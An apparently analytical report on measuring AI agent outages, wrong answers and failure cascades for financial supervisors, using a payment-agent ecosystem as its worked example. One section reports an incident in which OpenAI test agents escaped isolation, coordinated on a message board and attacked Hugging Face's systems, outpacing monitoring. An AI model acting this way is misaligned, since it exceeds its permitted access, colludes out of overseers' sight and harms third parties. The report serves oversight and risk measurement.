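By mid-2026 the FPC seems to have added no tolerance for any other vital service. In the operational resilience section of the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meetings* (2025), the FPC asks firms to keep building resilience and sets no new limit. The headline decisions of June 2026 include no new tolerance either, and the only tolerance Oakes mentioned in her speech was the one for critical payments. UK regulators consulted on more detailed expectations for cyber resilience in November 2026, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026) notes that the proposals create no new rules.

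### When an outage starts and ends

A limit on the length of outages is useful only if everyone measures length in the same way. Suppose 1,000 payments arrive in the payment ecosystem every hour until 17:00, all due by 18:00. The agents can process 1,500 an hour. While the agents are down, staff can process 200 an hour by hand, then return to other work when the agents are back. One day, every agent stops at noon and returns at 14:00.

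| Time | What happens | Payments waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Agents stop and staff take over | 0 |
| 12:20 | The provider announces a problem | 267 |
| 14:00 | Agents return | 1,600 |
| 17:00 | The last payments arrive | 100 |
| 17:04 | The queue is empty | 0 |

The provider's status page would show an outage of 1 hour 40 minutes, and the agents were down for two hours, but payments were late for just over five hours. The queue shrinks slowly because new payments keep arriving, leaving the agents enough capacity to clear only 500 old ones an hour. The supervisor should record all three times, but the tolerance should apply to how long payments are late, because suppliers are still waiting for money after the model comes back.

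A large real outage followed the same pattern in October 2025, when a fault in the system that directs traffic to one of Amazon's databases disrupted its cloud region in Virginia. Engineers fixed the original fault in about three hours, but other services that depended on the database took much longer to recover, and the disruption lasted most of a day. Google's cloud had a shorter but wider outage in June 2025, when a faulty configuration change spread to its regions around the world within seconds. Some regions recovered later than others because so many servers restarted at once that they overloaded a system they needed. The calculation for the payment agents assumes that all 1,000 return at full speed, which may be optimistic for the same reason.

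Outages like Google's may become more common. In June 2026 the FPC warned that AI is helping attackers find software weaknesses faster, so firms will have to install fixes more often and more quickly, which could itself cause errors and outages. The Bank of England published the warning in the record of the meeting.

Many failures are partial, and an average failure rate can hide which businesses are affected. If 10 per cent of requests to a model fail, the failures might be spread evenly, and an agent that tries each request up to three times would fail on only one request in a thousand. Or they might be all the requests from 10 per cent of businesses, which would have no service at all. The supervisor should therefore count the businesses that cannot pay as well as the requests that fail.

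It can combine length and volume by adding up the time that every payment waits. In the two-hour outage, the total is about 4,150 payment-hours, an average of 50 minutes for each of the 5,000 payments that arrive between 12:00 and 17:00. If only the 450 businesses on model 1 had lost their agents, the total would have been about 1,870. The total is useful for comparing outages, but it should not replace the deadline, because a thousand payments an hour late may do less harm than ten that miss payday.

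Uncertainty about how long an outage will last also does damage, according to the Bank of England's 2024 paper. A business that expects model 1 back within ten minutes will probably wait, while one that expects it back tomorrow will call in staff or switch models. It therefore helps to record when the provider first gave an estimate and how accurate it was.

### A limit for the payment ecosystem

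The tolerance for this ecosystem can follow the FPC's example and require every payment that arrives by 17:00 to leave by 18:00 the same day. The businesses and their suppliers then need to know how long an outage can last before payments miss this deadline.

Suppose all the agents stop at noon, with no payments waiting, and stay down for L hours. Another 5,000 payments will arrive by 17:00. Staff can process 200L of them during the outage, and the agents can process 1,500 an hour for the rest of the six hours until the deadline. To finish on time:

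200L + 1,500(6 − L) ≥ 5,000

9,000 − 1,300L ≥ 5,000

L ≤ 4,000 ÷ 1,300 ≈ 3.1 hours

Without an outage, the agents could process 9,000 payments before the deadline, 4,000 more than they need to. Each hour of outage uses up 1,300 of that spare capacity, because the agents miss 1,500 payments and staff process 200 of them. The agents have to be working again by about 15:05.

If the outage starts at 15:00, only 2,000 more payments will arrive, but there are only three hours left:

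200L + 1,500(3 − L) ≥ 2,000

L ≤ 2,500 ÷ 1,300 ≈ 1.9 hours

The agents have to be back by about 16:55. The tolerance is the same in both cases, but the limit for the later outage is more than an hour shorter. Between noon and 16:45, the permitted length falls by 23 minutes for each hour later that the outage starts. After 16:45, so few payments are still to come that staff can handle them without the agents. A single limit that was safe at any time of day would have to be 75 minutes, much stricter than necessary in the morning. A deadline by the clock works better here than a fixed number of hours.

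The permitted length also depends on how much the ecosystem can process during and after the outage:

| Situation | Longest outage from 12:00 | Longest outage from 15:00 |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 3.1 hours | 1.9 hours |
| No staff can take over | 2.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Staff can process 400 payments an hour | 3.6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Agents can process only 1,200 an hour | 2.2 hours | 1.6 hours |
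| Payday, with 1,400 payments arriving an hour | 1.5 hours | 1.3 hours |

The agents need their extra capacity of 300 payments an hour to clear the queue after an outage, so losing it shortens the permitted outage by more than losing all the staff does. A business might see this capacity as waste, because agents that process 1,200 payments an hour can easily handle a normal day. On payday, the limit for an outage that starts at noon is half as long as usual, which is why the PRA wants tolerances to hold at peak times.

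Paying the most urgent bills first helps more than any change in the table. If three in ten payments are critical and everyone processes those first, they will all leave on time even if an outage starting at noon lasts 5.8 hours. If the outage starts at 15:00, staff can send all the critical payments without the agents. The businesses have to know which payments are critical, and some customers will wait longer so that others can be paid. British banks had a similar worry, and after an exercise in 2024 the authorities clarified that banks' duty to treat customers fairly should not stop them from prioritising payments to protect financial stability, according to Oakes.

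The same limits apply when only model 1 fails. Its 450 businesses would have 45 per cent of the payments, the staff and the agents' capacity, so they would still have 3.1 hours from noon. The ecosystem as a whole would be sending 64 per cent of its payments as they arrived, but the businesses on model 1 would be sending only 20 per cent. Some of them would have less than 3.1 hours, because the calculation treats all the staff as one team, when a business with nobody to take over cannot use another's staff.

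Two outages that are each within their limits can together break the tolerance. If the agents are down for 1.6 hours from noon and again for 1.6 hours from 15:00, 160 payments are still waiting at 18:00, because the second outage starts with 580 payments already in the queue. Once the agents are back from one outage, the businesses should recalculate how long another could last without breaking the tolerance.

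The limits also show when businesses have to act. If moving to a backup model takes an hour, a business whose agent fails at noon has to start the move by 14:05, and one whose agent fails at 15:00 has to start by 15:55. Waiting for the provider to fix the problem uses up the time before that deadline.

### Why uptime misleads

Providers usually describe their reliability as uptime. An uptime of 99.9 per cent over 30 days allows about 43 minutes of downtime. The figure does not show whether the downtime comes in one block or in 43 separate minutes, or whether it comes at 3:00 or at 16:00.

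A promise of 99.5 per cent uptime allows 3.6 hours of downtime a month. If the model is down for about seven minutes every day, no payment will be late. If it instead goes down once, at 15:00, for the full 3.6 hours, staff can send only 600 of the 2,000 payments still to come, and 1,400 will miss the deadline. Uptime is the same in both cases. A provider with 99 per cent uptime could do less harm than one with 99.5 per cent if its outages were short and frequent.

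Agents that work on long tasks can lose much more time to a short outage than the outage itself lasts. Suppose a task takes 30 minutes and the agent has to start again whenever the model fails. A busy agent would then lose about 16 minutes on average to a one-minute outage, including 15 minutes of work it has to redo. With 43 such outages in a 30-day month, it would lose more than 11 hours, even though the provider had kept its promise of 99.9 per cent availability. An agent that saves its progress would lose much less.

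An agent also needs several services at once. If a payment requires a model, a cloud service and a directory of bank details, and these each work 99.9 per cent of the time and fail independently, all three will be working only 99.7 per cent of the time. That is about 130 minutes of downtime a month.

Uptime figures also depend on how a contract defines downtime. If it counts only the minutes in which more than 5 per cent of requests fail, a provider that fails 4 per cent of requests all month will report an uptime of 100 per cent. Contracts may also exclude planned maintenance. A supervisor would learn more from a list of every outage, with its start, its end and the businesses it stopped, and could use it to calculate any uptime figure.

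### What happened when ChatGPT went down

Outages also show how much people depend on a service, because they remove it suddenly and usually for reasons unrelated to its users. Economists call such an event a natural experiment. *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors relied on ChatGPT.

*Generative AI and the stock market*, an article by Chong from a Singapore university, reports that researchers there identified eight major ChatGPT outages during American trading hours between February and August 2023. The outages lasted from about 18 minutes to four hours and averaged around two hours. They fell on different days and at different times, so the market's usual daily rhythm is unlikely to explain the study's results. The researchers also checked the news for other services that failed at the same time.

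Trading volume fell significantly during the outages. Chong estimates the fall at roughly 10 per cent of average volume, and Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, an article from the same university, at roughly 6 per cent. Either figure is large for a product less than a year old, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on the exact size.

The fall in trading volume became clear only about 30 minutes after an outage began. If ChatGPT had been placing trades directly, volume should have dropped at once, so investors were probably using it to understand information before they traded. Other results support this. The fall was larger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, and for companies with more shares in the hands of institutions that trade often. Prices also moved less in response to trades, which suggests fewer well-informed investors were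 trading.

*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026), a later study, found a similar effect among small investors. In five-minute periods during ChatGPT outages, retail trading volume was 5.6 per cent lower than in other periods. The result held when the study left out outages of less than 30 minutes and days with company news or major economic announcements.

Neither study shows that the outages did any harm, since some investors may have traded later. Qiang Cheng, a co-author of the first study, told Lee that fears of a market shutdown were "unwarranted" because large institutions use several competing tools. That is reasonable for an outage at one company, but less reassuring if the competing tools run on the same cloud or lack the capacity for everyone who wants to switch. The data also come from a time when people read the chatbot's answers and acted on them. Agents that act alone could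 stop immediately, without the half-hour delay.

A supervisor could use the same method on payments. When model 1 goes down, the supervisor could compare the number of payments from the 450 businesses that use it with the number at the same time on other days, using the businesses on models 2 and 3 as a control group. An 80 per cent fall would mean that the businesses had little beyond their staff to fall back on, while a 20 per cent fall would mean that most fallbacks were working. This would be better evidence than a survey in which businesses describe their own backup plans, but it would not show the effects of outages longer than those that have already happened.

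### When the service runs but gives wrong answers

It is harder to limit the length of an outage when a service keeps running but gives wrong answers, because nobody knows when to start counting. In August and September 2025, several bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. The company took weeks to find and fix them all, while the service was up by any ordinary measure.

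A time limit does not suit this kind of failure. If agents handle 1,000 payments an hour and start sending 2 per cent of them to the wrong account, an hour of the fault produces 20 wrong payments, but if the share is 0.2 per cent, it produces two. A supervisor can set the tolerance as a number or value of wrong payments, which is the natural unit.

To meet this limit, the businesses have to check a sample of payments. Suppose staff check 50 of the 1,000 payments every hour, chosen at random, and always recognise a wrong one. Each wrong payment then has a one in 20 chance of being checked, so on average the agents will have sent 20 wrong payments by the time staff find the first. This average is the same for common and rare faults, because a rare fault takes longer to find but causes fewer wrong payments per hour. The supervisor could also be 95 per cent sure that staff would find the fault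 before the sixtieth wrong payment. To halve these numbers, staff would have to check about twice as many payments.

The arithmetic depends on the checker being independent. If businesses use another AI model to check the payments, it may misread the same invoices, because models' errors are correlated. The arithmetic also doesn't account for the size of payments, so businesses should check large ones more often.

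Once the businesses find the fault, they must choose between switching off the agents, which causes an outage subject to the 18:00 deadline, and leaving them on, which sends more wrong payments. The PRA acknowledges that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for instance when a firm cannot trust its data, and does not want a tolerance to push firms into inappropriate actions. The supervisor of the payment ecosystem should likewise state in writing that businesses may miss the deadline in such cases, or they may keep a faulty agent running just to meet it. The supervisor could also require them to explain afterwards why they missed it, to discourage misuse of the exception.

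### When staff can no longer take over

The limit of 3.1 hours is based on the assumption that staff can process 200 payments an hour. That may be true in the year after a business introduces agents, when the people who used to do the work are still there. Later, some will have left, and others will have forgotten the steps or lost their access to the banking software. New staff may never have made a payment by hand.

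The loss of manual skill is easy to miss because it has little effect on short outages. If staff could process only 100 payments an hour instead of 200, the longest permitted outage from noon would fall from 3.1 hours to 2.9. The effect would be much larger if the agents did not return that day. Of the 1,500 critical payments that arrive between noon and 17:00, staff could send 1,200 by 18:00 at the old speed and 600 at half that speed. If nobody remembered how to do the work, staff could send none.

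A business's plan can therefore get worse every year while the document that describes it stays the same. The supervisor should ask for the measured speed of the staff who would take over, with the date of the measurement, and calculate the limits from that. Businesses could measure this speed, and keep staff in practice, by having them process real payments by hand for an hour every month. This would cost some money and probably cause a few mistakes, and businesses that adopted agents to save on staff will be tempted to skip it.

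## Measuring how far a failure spreads between agents

An agent can fail because another agent gave it bad information, even if its own model and software have no faults. A supervisor who records only outages and wrong payments will see the damage but not how it spread, and so cannot tell whether the next mistake is likely to reach a few businesses or hundreds.

### What to record about a cascade

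Suppose the payment agents can ask one another for suppliers' bank details. One morning, agent A saves a wrong account number for a supplier, and other agents copy it:

| Agent | Saved the wrong number at | Copied it from |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9:00 | – |
| B | 9:20 | A |
| C | 9:40 | A |
| D | 10:00 | C |
| E | 10:10 | C |
| F | 10:40 | C |
| G | 11:30 | E |

The cascade's size is seven agents. Its depth, the number of steps in its longest chain, is three (A to C, C to E, and E to G). Its speed depends on the generation interval, the time between an agent's failure and the failures it causes. The median interval here is 35 minutes, so if staff need two hours to spot a wrong number, the failure would usually have spread several steps by then.

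The number of agents affected is a poor measure of the harm. If F sent £900,000 to the wrong account and the other six sent £10,000 each, F would account for 94 per cent of the lost money. The supervisor should therefore also record the money involved, the number of businesses that could not pay on time, and the number of saved records that someone has to correct. The saved records matter because a wrong number can cause new errors long after staff have fixed the agent that first saved it.

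The count also needs a rule for when an agent has failed. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count an agent as failed only if its output relies on the error, so an agent that mentions a false claim to reject it does not count. For the payment agents, it would also help to record which ones received the wrong number and rejected it, because this shows how well the checks work.

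### Telling a cascade from a shared cause

If 40 agents save the same wrong number in one morning, they may have copied it from one another (a cascade), or they may all have read it in the same online directory (a common-cause failure). Nagaraj and Lee model these failures separately because each needs a different remedy. Cutting links between agents can contain a cascade, but it doesn't fix a fault in something they all share.

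The order in which agents fail rules out some explanations, since an agent cannot have received an error from one that failed later, but it rarely shows whether the failure spread between them. Agents that check a faulty shared directory every few hours would fail one after another, which looks like spreading even if they never exchanged a message.

Message records are better evidence because they show whether a failed agent received the wrong number from an agent that already had it, and whether it used that number. The supervisor can also compare agents with the same model and tools. If agents that received no message failed as often as those that did, the messages probably made little difference.

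Many events will include both starting and caused failures. If 30 of the 40 agents read the directory and the other ten copied the number from them, the supervisor should record 30 starting failures and ten caused ones. The classification can change the results completely. If model 1 goes down and stops 450 agents, a careless record could show one agent bringing down 449 others, when no agent affected any other.

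### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of other agents that one failing agent causes to fail. It comes from epidemiology, and the simplest way to use it is in a branching model, where every failure has the same chance of causing others.

One starting failure causes R more on average, those cause R² in the next generation, and so on. If R is below 1, the average total size, including the first failure, is:

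1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

For the payment agents, an R of 0.8 gives an average cascade of 5 agents and an R of 0.95 gives 20. A small increase in R therefore enlarges the average cascade much more when R is already high.

If R is above 1, the sum has no limit. A cascade can still die out by chance, but it can also grow until too few unaffected agents remain to sustain it. With an R of 1.2 in a population of 1,000 where any agent can affect any other, about three in ten initial failures would set off a large cascade of roughly 310 agents.

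In a small network, the risk of a failure spreading widely rises gradually as R passes 1, so a supervisor should not treat an R of 0.99 as safe and 1.01 as disastrous. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, simulated a false claim spreading among 32 agents, with 500 runs for each setting. At least seven agents adopted the claim in 4.6 per cent of runs at an R of 0.64 and in 19.6 per cent at 1.20.

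The same formula applies to agents that create other agents. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) counts only new agents that receive authority to act, because the others cannot continue the risky chain. If each agent creates four helpers on average and one helper in five receives authority, R is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and an average chain contains five agents with authority. If one in four receives authority, R reaches 1 and the average chain length has no limit, even though each agent still creates four helpers on average.

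### Why a few large cascades do most of the damage

The average doesn't show how much cascades vary. The table assumes that the number of failures each agent causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent chance events, and that there are always unaffected agents left.

| R | Average size | Starting failures that spread no further | Cascades of at least 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
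| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | practically never |
| 0.8 | 5 | 45% | 1 in 700 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39% | 1 in 24 |

When R rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the average cascade quadruples in size, from 5 agents to 20, but a cascade of at least 100 agents becomes about 29 times as likely. At 0.95, cascades this large make up only 4 per cent of the total but include more than 60 per cent of all failures. In an ecosystem of only 1,000 agents, the average at 0.95 would be well below 20, because a large cascade leaves fewer agents that could still fail.

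Cascade sizes are heavy-tailed when very large cascades are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. When R is below 1, each generation is smaller on average than the last, which eventually cuts off the long chains. The cut-off moves to larger sizes as R approaches 1 and disappears at exactly 1. Sizes then follow a power law, so the number of cascades falls by a fixed proportion with each tenfold increase in size. *Emergent Macro-Criticality from Micro-Critical Agents* (2026) gives the standard result that the chance of a cascade of size S is proportional to S to the power of −3/2. Cascades of at least 1,000 agents would then be about a third as common as cascades of at least 100.

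### Networks with hubs

The simple formula treats all agents alike, but some can affect far more agents than others. Suppose ten of the 1,000 payment agents maintain lists of bank details that the others consult. The average numbers of failures that one failure causes directly are:

| | After a failure of a list agent | After a failure of any other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Further list agents that fail | 0 | 0.02 |
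| Further other agents that fail | 20 | 0.1 |

The correct R is the largest eigenvalue of this table, which is the factor by which failures multiply per generation once the mix of failing agents has settled. Here it is 0.68, because the rare failures that reach a list agent then spread to 20 more. Averaging over all 1,000 agents gives only about 0.32 further failures per failure, which makes the spread look smaller than it is. In this model, a cascade reaches two agents on average if it starts at an ordinary agent and about 42 if it starts at a list agent.

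The eigenvalue can also make a network look safer than it is. If each agent passes work only to the next one in a line, the eigenvalue is zero because the cascade must end at the last agent. But an error could still reach every agent before then. A supervisor should therefore also calculate the average number of agents an error reaches from each starting point.

Counting links is a poor substitute for either figure. Niu and colleagues show that R rises with the number of links if each link carries the same amount of communication. If each agent instead divides a fixed amount among its contacts, and all agents are equally likely to adopt an error, R does not depend on the number of links. The supervisor needs to know how many messages pass along the links and how often agents act on those messages.

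### What experiments have found

Xie and colleagues planted one error in six software frameworks for teams of agents and tracked how far it spread. They put the error, an outdated notice about a move to a new data source, in the first agent's instructions. Two frameworks arranged agents in a chain, two in a star around a central agent, and two in a mesh where agents shared their messages widely. In five of the six, every agent adopted the error, even in some teams that had an agent to review the work.

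Where the error started mattered as much as it does with the list agents. In the two star-shaped teams, an error planted in the central agent reached every agent, while one planted in an outer agent reached 9.7 per cent of one team and 15.9 per cent of the other.

Xie and colleagues also fitted a model with two rates: the chance that an agent adopts an error from a contact in each round, and the share of affected agents that drop it again. They estimated that only 0 to 2.5 per cent of affected agents recovered per round. These results are probably worse than in a typical deployment, because agents tend to trust their instructions. When the researchers put a bare false claim into ordinary messages, it usually reached the final result in fewer than 12 per cent of runs.

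Niu and colleagues tested how the number of links affects spread, using six copies of the model grok-4.3 and 36 invented tasks. They gave one agent a false answer and counted how many of its neighbours adopted it:

| | Neighbours per agent | Neighbours that adopted the error | Share of neighbours that did | Share of the other five agents eventually affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.667 | 33% | 20% |
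| Partly linked | 4 | 1.333 | 33% | 33% |
| Fully linked | 5 | 1.667 | 33% | 33% |

The researchers measured the last column on only 12 of the tasks. Measuring R from the first step alone can be misleading. In the fully linked group, the first agent affected 1.667 others, above the threshold of 1, but the error then stopped because everyone had already seen it.

The share stayed at one third because of the experiment's design. The researchers told each agent how reliable its own information was and gave the false report a reliability of 0.80. All 420 decisions followed from comparing these numbers, and only two of the six agents had information less reliable than the report. The experiment shows that more links expose more agents to an error, but it cannot show how readily models accept false reports in practice.

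Evidence on longer tasks is less clear-cut. *World Model Science* (2026) reports 22 experiments on how errors build up in long-running agents. Under more stress, errors became more persistent and spread to later steps that depended on them, but no sharp threshold held across settings. The remedies that worked also varied by setting.

### Estimating R from failure records

In a complete record, every failure either started by itself or had an earlier failure as its cause. Once the cascades are over, R is therefore approximately:

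R ≈ 1 − (starting failures ÷ all failures)

A year with 200 starting failures and 1,000 failures in total gives an R of 0.8. If the number of failures each agent causes varies only by chance, the margin of error is about ±0.06.

The margin of error on R is wider if a few agents do most of the spreading. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), an experiment on harmful content that passes between agents through shared files, measures this concentration with a dispersion parameter, k. A small k means that most affected agents pass the content to nobody and a few pass it to many. The three largest spreaders in the experiment affected 19, 16 and 12 agents directly. If k were 0.3 among the payment agents, the margin would almost double, to about 0.11.

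The main traps concern what the record leaves out:

- Small cascades go unseen. Staff may fix a single wrong number without telling anyone. If the supervisor missed every failure that spread no further, about 90 of the 200, the estimate would rise from 0.80 to 0.88.
- Missing message records have the opposite effect. If the supervisor could not trace a fifth of the 800 caused failures, it would count them as starting failures, and the estimate would fall to 0.64.
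- R changes within a cascade, because fewer unaffected agents remain. *Share-Borne AI Virus* therefore reports R separately for agents affected early and late. The early figure shows better what a new error could do.
- R also changes with conditions. Staff who check unusual bank details on a quiet day may wave them through on payday, and a software update may let agents consult one another more often. An annual average of 0.8 could include a few days above 1.

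A supervisor without message records can estimate R from how failures cluster in time. *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) applies one method for this, which comes from the study of neural networks. If failures arrive in generations and new ones start at a steady rate, the correlation between the number of failures in one generation and the number k generations later is proportional to R to the power of k. If R is 0.8, the correlation falls by a fifth with each generation. Missing a random share of the failures lowers every correlation by the same factor without changing the rate of decline, so the method can work with an incomplete record.

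Hawkes processes extend the idea to failures at irregular times. Each failure temporarily raises the rate of further failures, and the effect then fades:

rate at time t = μ + Σ Rβe^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the rate of failures that start by themselves, tᵢ is the time of each past failure, and β sets how fast the effect fades. Each failure eventually adds R more on average, so the long-run rate of all failures is μ ÷ (1 − R). If two failures a day start by themselves, the total is ten a day at an R of 0.8 and 40 at 0.95. Nagaraj and Lee show that when groups of agents affect one another to different degrees, the threshold again depends on the largest eigenvalue, but they did not fit the model to real agents.

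With these methods, anything that makes failures cluster can look like contagion. If agents handle most invoices between 9:00 and 10:00, they will make most of their mistakes then too, and a model that assumes a constant μ will overestimate R. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) raises a related problem in a study of Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another. Most comments received no reply, and most replies arrived within seconds. Eziz cautions that the platform's ranking of posts or the agents' schedules could produce similar patterns, and does not claim that the replies follow a Hawkes process.

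### Why R can warn before a large cascade

The size of the largest recorded cascade is a poor warning sign because it depends on a single rare event. R is calculated from every recorded failure, including small ones, so it can rise before a large cascade occurs.

Suppose R for the payment agents rose from 0.5 to 0.95 after businesses let their agents share more information. One cascade in 24 would now reach at least 100 agents, but there is a 43 per cent chance that none of the first 20 would. In that case, a supervisor who looked only for large cascades might miss the change, although the average size of those 20 would be about 7.6 agents, up from 2, which implies an R of about 0.87. This estimate is below the true 0.95 because the record has no large cascades yet, but it is high enough to justify an investigation.

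The warning relies on large cascades spreading in the same way as small ones, which is not always true. *The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions* (2026) studies networks whose parts depend on one another, and measures the branching factor as the number of new failures divided by the number in the step before. In networks where parts depend only on others nearby, slow branching first produced a dense patch of failures, and the network collapsed when that patch spread through it. In the payment ecosystem, staff could probably correct a few wrong numbers at one bank, but several hundred in a single afternoon might overwhelm them and delay everyone's payments. An R estimated from small cascades would not include this effect.

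### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to exchange messages. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research. Here, an agent "fails" when it takes part in activity outside its assigned task.

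By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The cascade therefore reached about 1,200 agents or about 700, depending on whether the supervisor counts unauthorised communication or only the attack.

The share of agents that took part depends even more on which agents are counted. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only a small minority reached the board. About 58 per cent of the agents that reached it took part in the attack. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, the share was over 90 per cent. Reporting only the share of all agents would hide how readily they joined once they were in contact with others.

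The activity also spread much faster than OpenAI responded to it. More than 50 agents were using the board within a few hours of the first message on 8 July, and hundreds joined the attack within hours on 11 July. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July and that it connected this activity to Hugging Face the next day.

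The total partly reflects when OpenAI started agents and when their runs ended. OpenAI added new agents to the board in further batches on 10 and 11 July, and many runs stopped at the same time early on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish. Estimating R from the growth in numbers would therefore count some of those launches as contagion. The reports show that some agents had far more influence than others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. A direct estimate of R would need a record of which agents brought in which others for all 1,200, and the reports do not include one.

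Shared causes also played a part. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the activity came from one internal model and roughly 5 per cent from a second, according to Redwood's summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Many agents on the same model met tasks they could not solve, so they had the same reason to look for help, and the messages then drew them into a joint effort. The published figures do not show how many would have acted the same way alone.

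Smaller events came first. OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May and an outage caused by heavy agent activity to 4 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, though it found this with monitoring tools it had improved after the incident. If it had tracked these exchanges and which agents they reached at the time, it could have seen the rise before any agent attacked another company.

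### What blackouts show about the largest cascades

Power grids have a much longer record of cascades, in which a failed line pushes its load onto other lines, which may then fail too. Engineers who studied North American blackouts from the 1980s and 1990s found that their sizes were heavy-tailed and roughly followed a power law. Some took this as a sign that grids naturally drift towards the critical point, because operators run them closer to their limits whenever things go well.

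Later statistical work found that a power law fitted the blackout data, but so did other heavy-tailed curves. The best known of these, the lognormal distribution, falls off faster at the largest sizes. Only about 200 large blackouts were on record, with a few dozen in the tail, which was too few to tell which curve was right. The choice matters most for events larger than any so far, because two curves that fit past blackouts equally well can give very different chances of one ten times as large.

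A similar dispute has arisen over AI agents, with far more data. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 19 million comments by about 185,000 agents on Moltbook. During the platform's launch, the sizes of the largest discussions followed a clean power law. Over the full eight months, a lognormal curve or a power law with a cut-off fitted better. Extrapolating from the first weeks would have overestimated the number of giant discussions.

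The heavy tail also did not mean that R was close to 1. In a branching process with R = 1, the depth and width of discussions would both grow in proportion to the square root of their size. On Moltbook, discussions grew almost entirely wider, because most agents replied to the original post. The median depth was three regardless of the number of comments. A popular post reaches many agents directly, as a fault in a shared model does. If the payment ecosystem produced a few very large failures with little depth, the supervisor should look for something the agents share before cutting the links between them.

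## Collecting the data

The four measures need records of which model each agent uses, when it stops, what mistakes it makes and where its information came from. Businesses, banks, cloud companies and model providers each hold some of these records, and most have no duty to share them. A supervisor will usually start with the cheapest sources and pay for better ones where it finds gaps:

| Source, cheapest first | Measures it can feed | How often | Main weakness |
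|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | Outage duration, and concentration roughly | Daily to yearly | Shows which tools exist, rarely what agents do with them |
| Surveys | Concentration | Yearly at best | The firms that answer may be unusual |
| Registers of suppliers and critical services | Concentration, including fallbacks | Yearly | Out of date, and weak on suppliers' own suppliers |
| Incident reports | Outage duration, joint outages, some large cascades | After each event | Leave out small events |
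| Records from platforms and model providers | All four | Continuously | Hard to obtain, and full of confidential detail |

### What financial authorities collect now

The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members for its October 2025 study of AI monitoring and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority of respondents collected data on AI use, mostly by surveying firms, but fewer than half did so every year and none did so more often.

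Most of these data show who uses AI, which is easier to find out than how the system could fail. Only a few authorities asked how critical a supplier's service was, and few collected anything on market correlations, the risk that firms with similar AI will trade alike. No direct indicators of that risk exist yet. The Board lists a measure of how AI models interact and the results of stress tests among the missing indicators.

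A direct indicator measures the quantity of interest, while a proxy measures something related to it. The Board's direct indicators of the spread of AI include inventories of AI uses, sorted by activity, type of AI and importance, and its proxies include patents, job advertisements and technology spending. It could offer only proxies for market correlations: how many institutions use each popular model or data source, whether prices move differently where AI is common, and how much autonomy AI systems have in important markets.

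Its suggestions match the four measures unevenly:

| Measure | Nearest indicator from the Board | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Critical AI services per provider, with estimates of the time needed to switch | Whether other providers have room |
| Correlated failure | Number of institutions using each model | How often different models make the same mistake |
| Outage duration | Firms' notifications of incidents at their AI suppliers | Outages too small to notify |
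| Cascade size | Banks' maps of the connections behind their critical operations | Whether errors travel along those connections |

The Board also says that the data should relate to a known vulnerability, cover firms of different types and sizes, follow established definitions where these exist, and arrive at regular intervals. The burden on firms should be proportionate to the risk, which often means adding questions to reports they already file.

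Collecting data regularly adds to the burden on respondents, so several members suggested cutting surveys to a few valuable questions. One authority credited its simple questions for a very high response to a voluntary survey. For the payment ecosystem, three questions a month would cover a lot: which model the agent uses, which cloud it runs on, and on which days it could not pay.

In 2026 the Board turned to what firms should do. The June consultation draft of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) proposed four practices on governance and eight on managing AI from selection to use. The 12 practices are not an international standard, and smaller firms can adapt them or use only the relevant ones.

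The Board strengthened its advice on agents in the final version of 15 October. Firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The Board also warned that an agent's capabilities can change when it gains tools or receives new prompts, as PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports. An inventory that describes an agent as it was when approved can soon be wrong. The practices don't require firms to report, but the triggers would produce useful data, because each request for approval can leave a dated record of what the agent was about to do.

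### Public data and the count of 177,000 tools

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau publishes survey results on whether businesses use AI to produce goods or services. But the survey doesn't distinguish a firm that drafts emails with AI from one whose agents send payments, and its coverage of the largest financial institutions is uneven.

Proxies can also mislead. AI's share of patent applications by the largest US banks levelled off in the three years before the Board's study, while the use of AI in finance was spreading quickly over roughly the same period. In Britain, the Bank of England found that the share of financial firms using AI rose from 58 to 75 per cent between 2022 and 2024.

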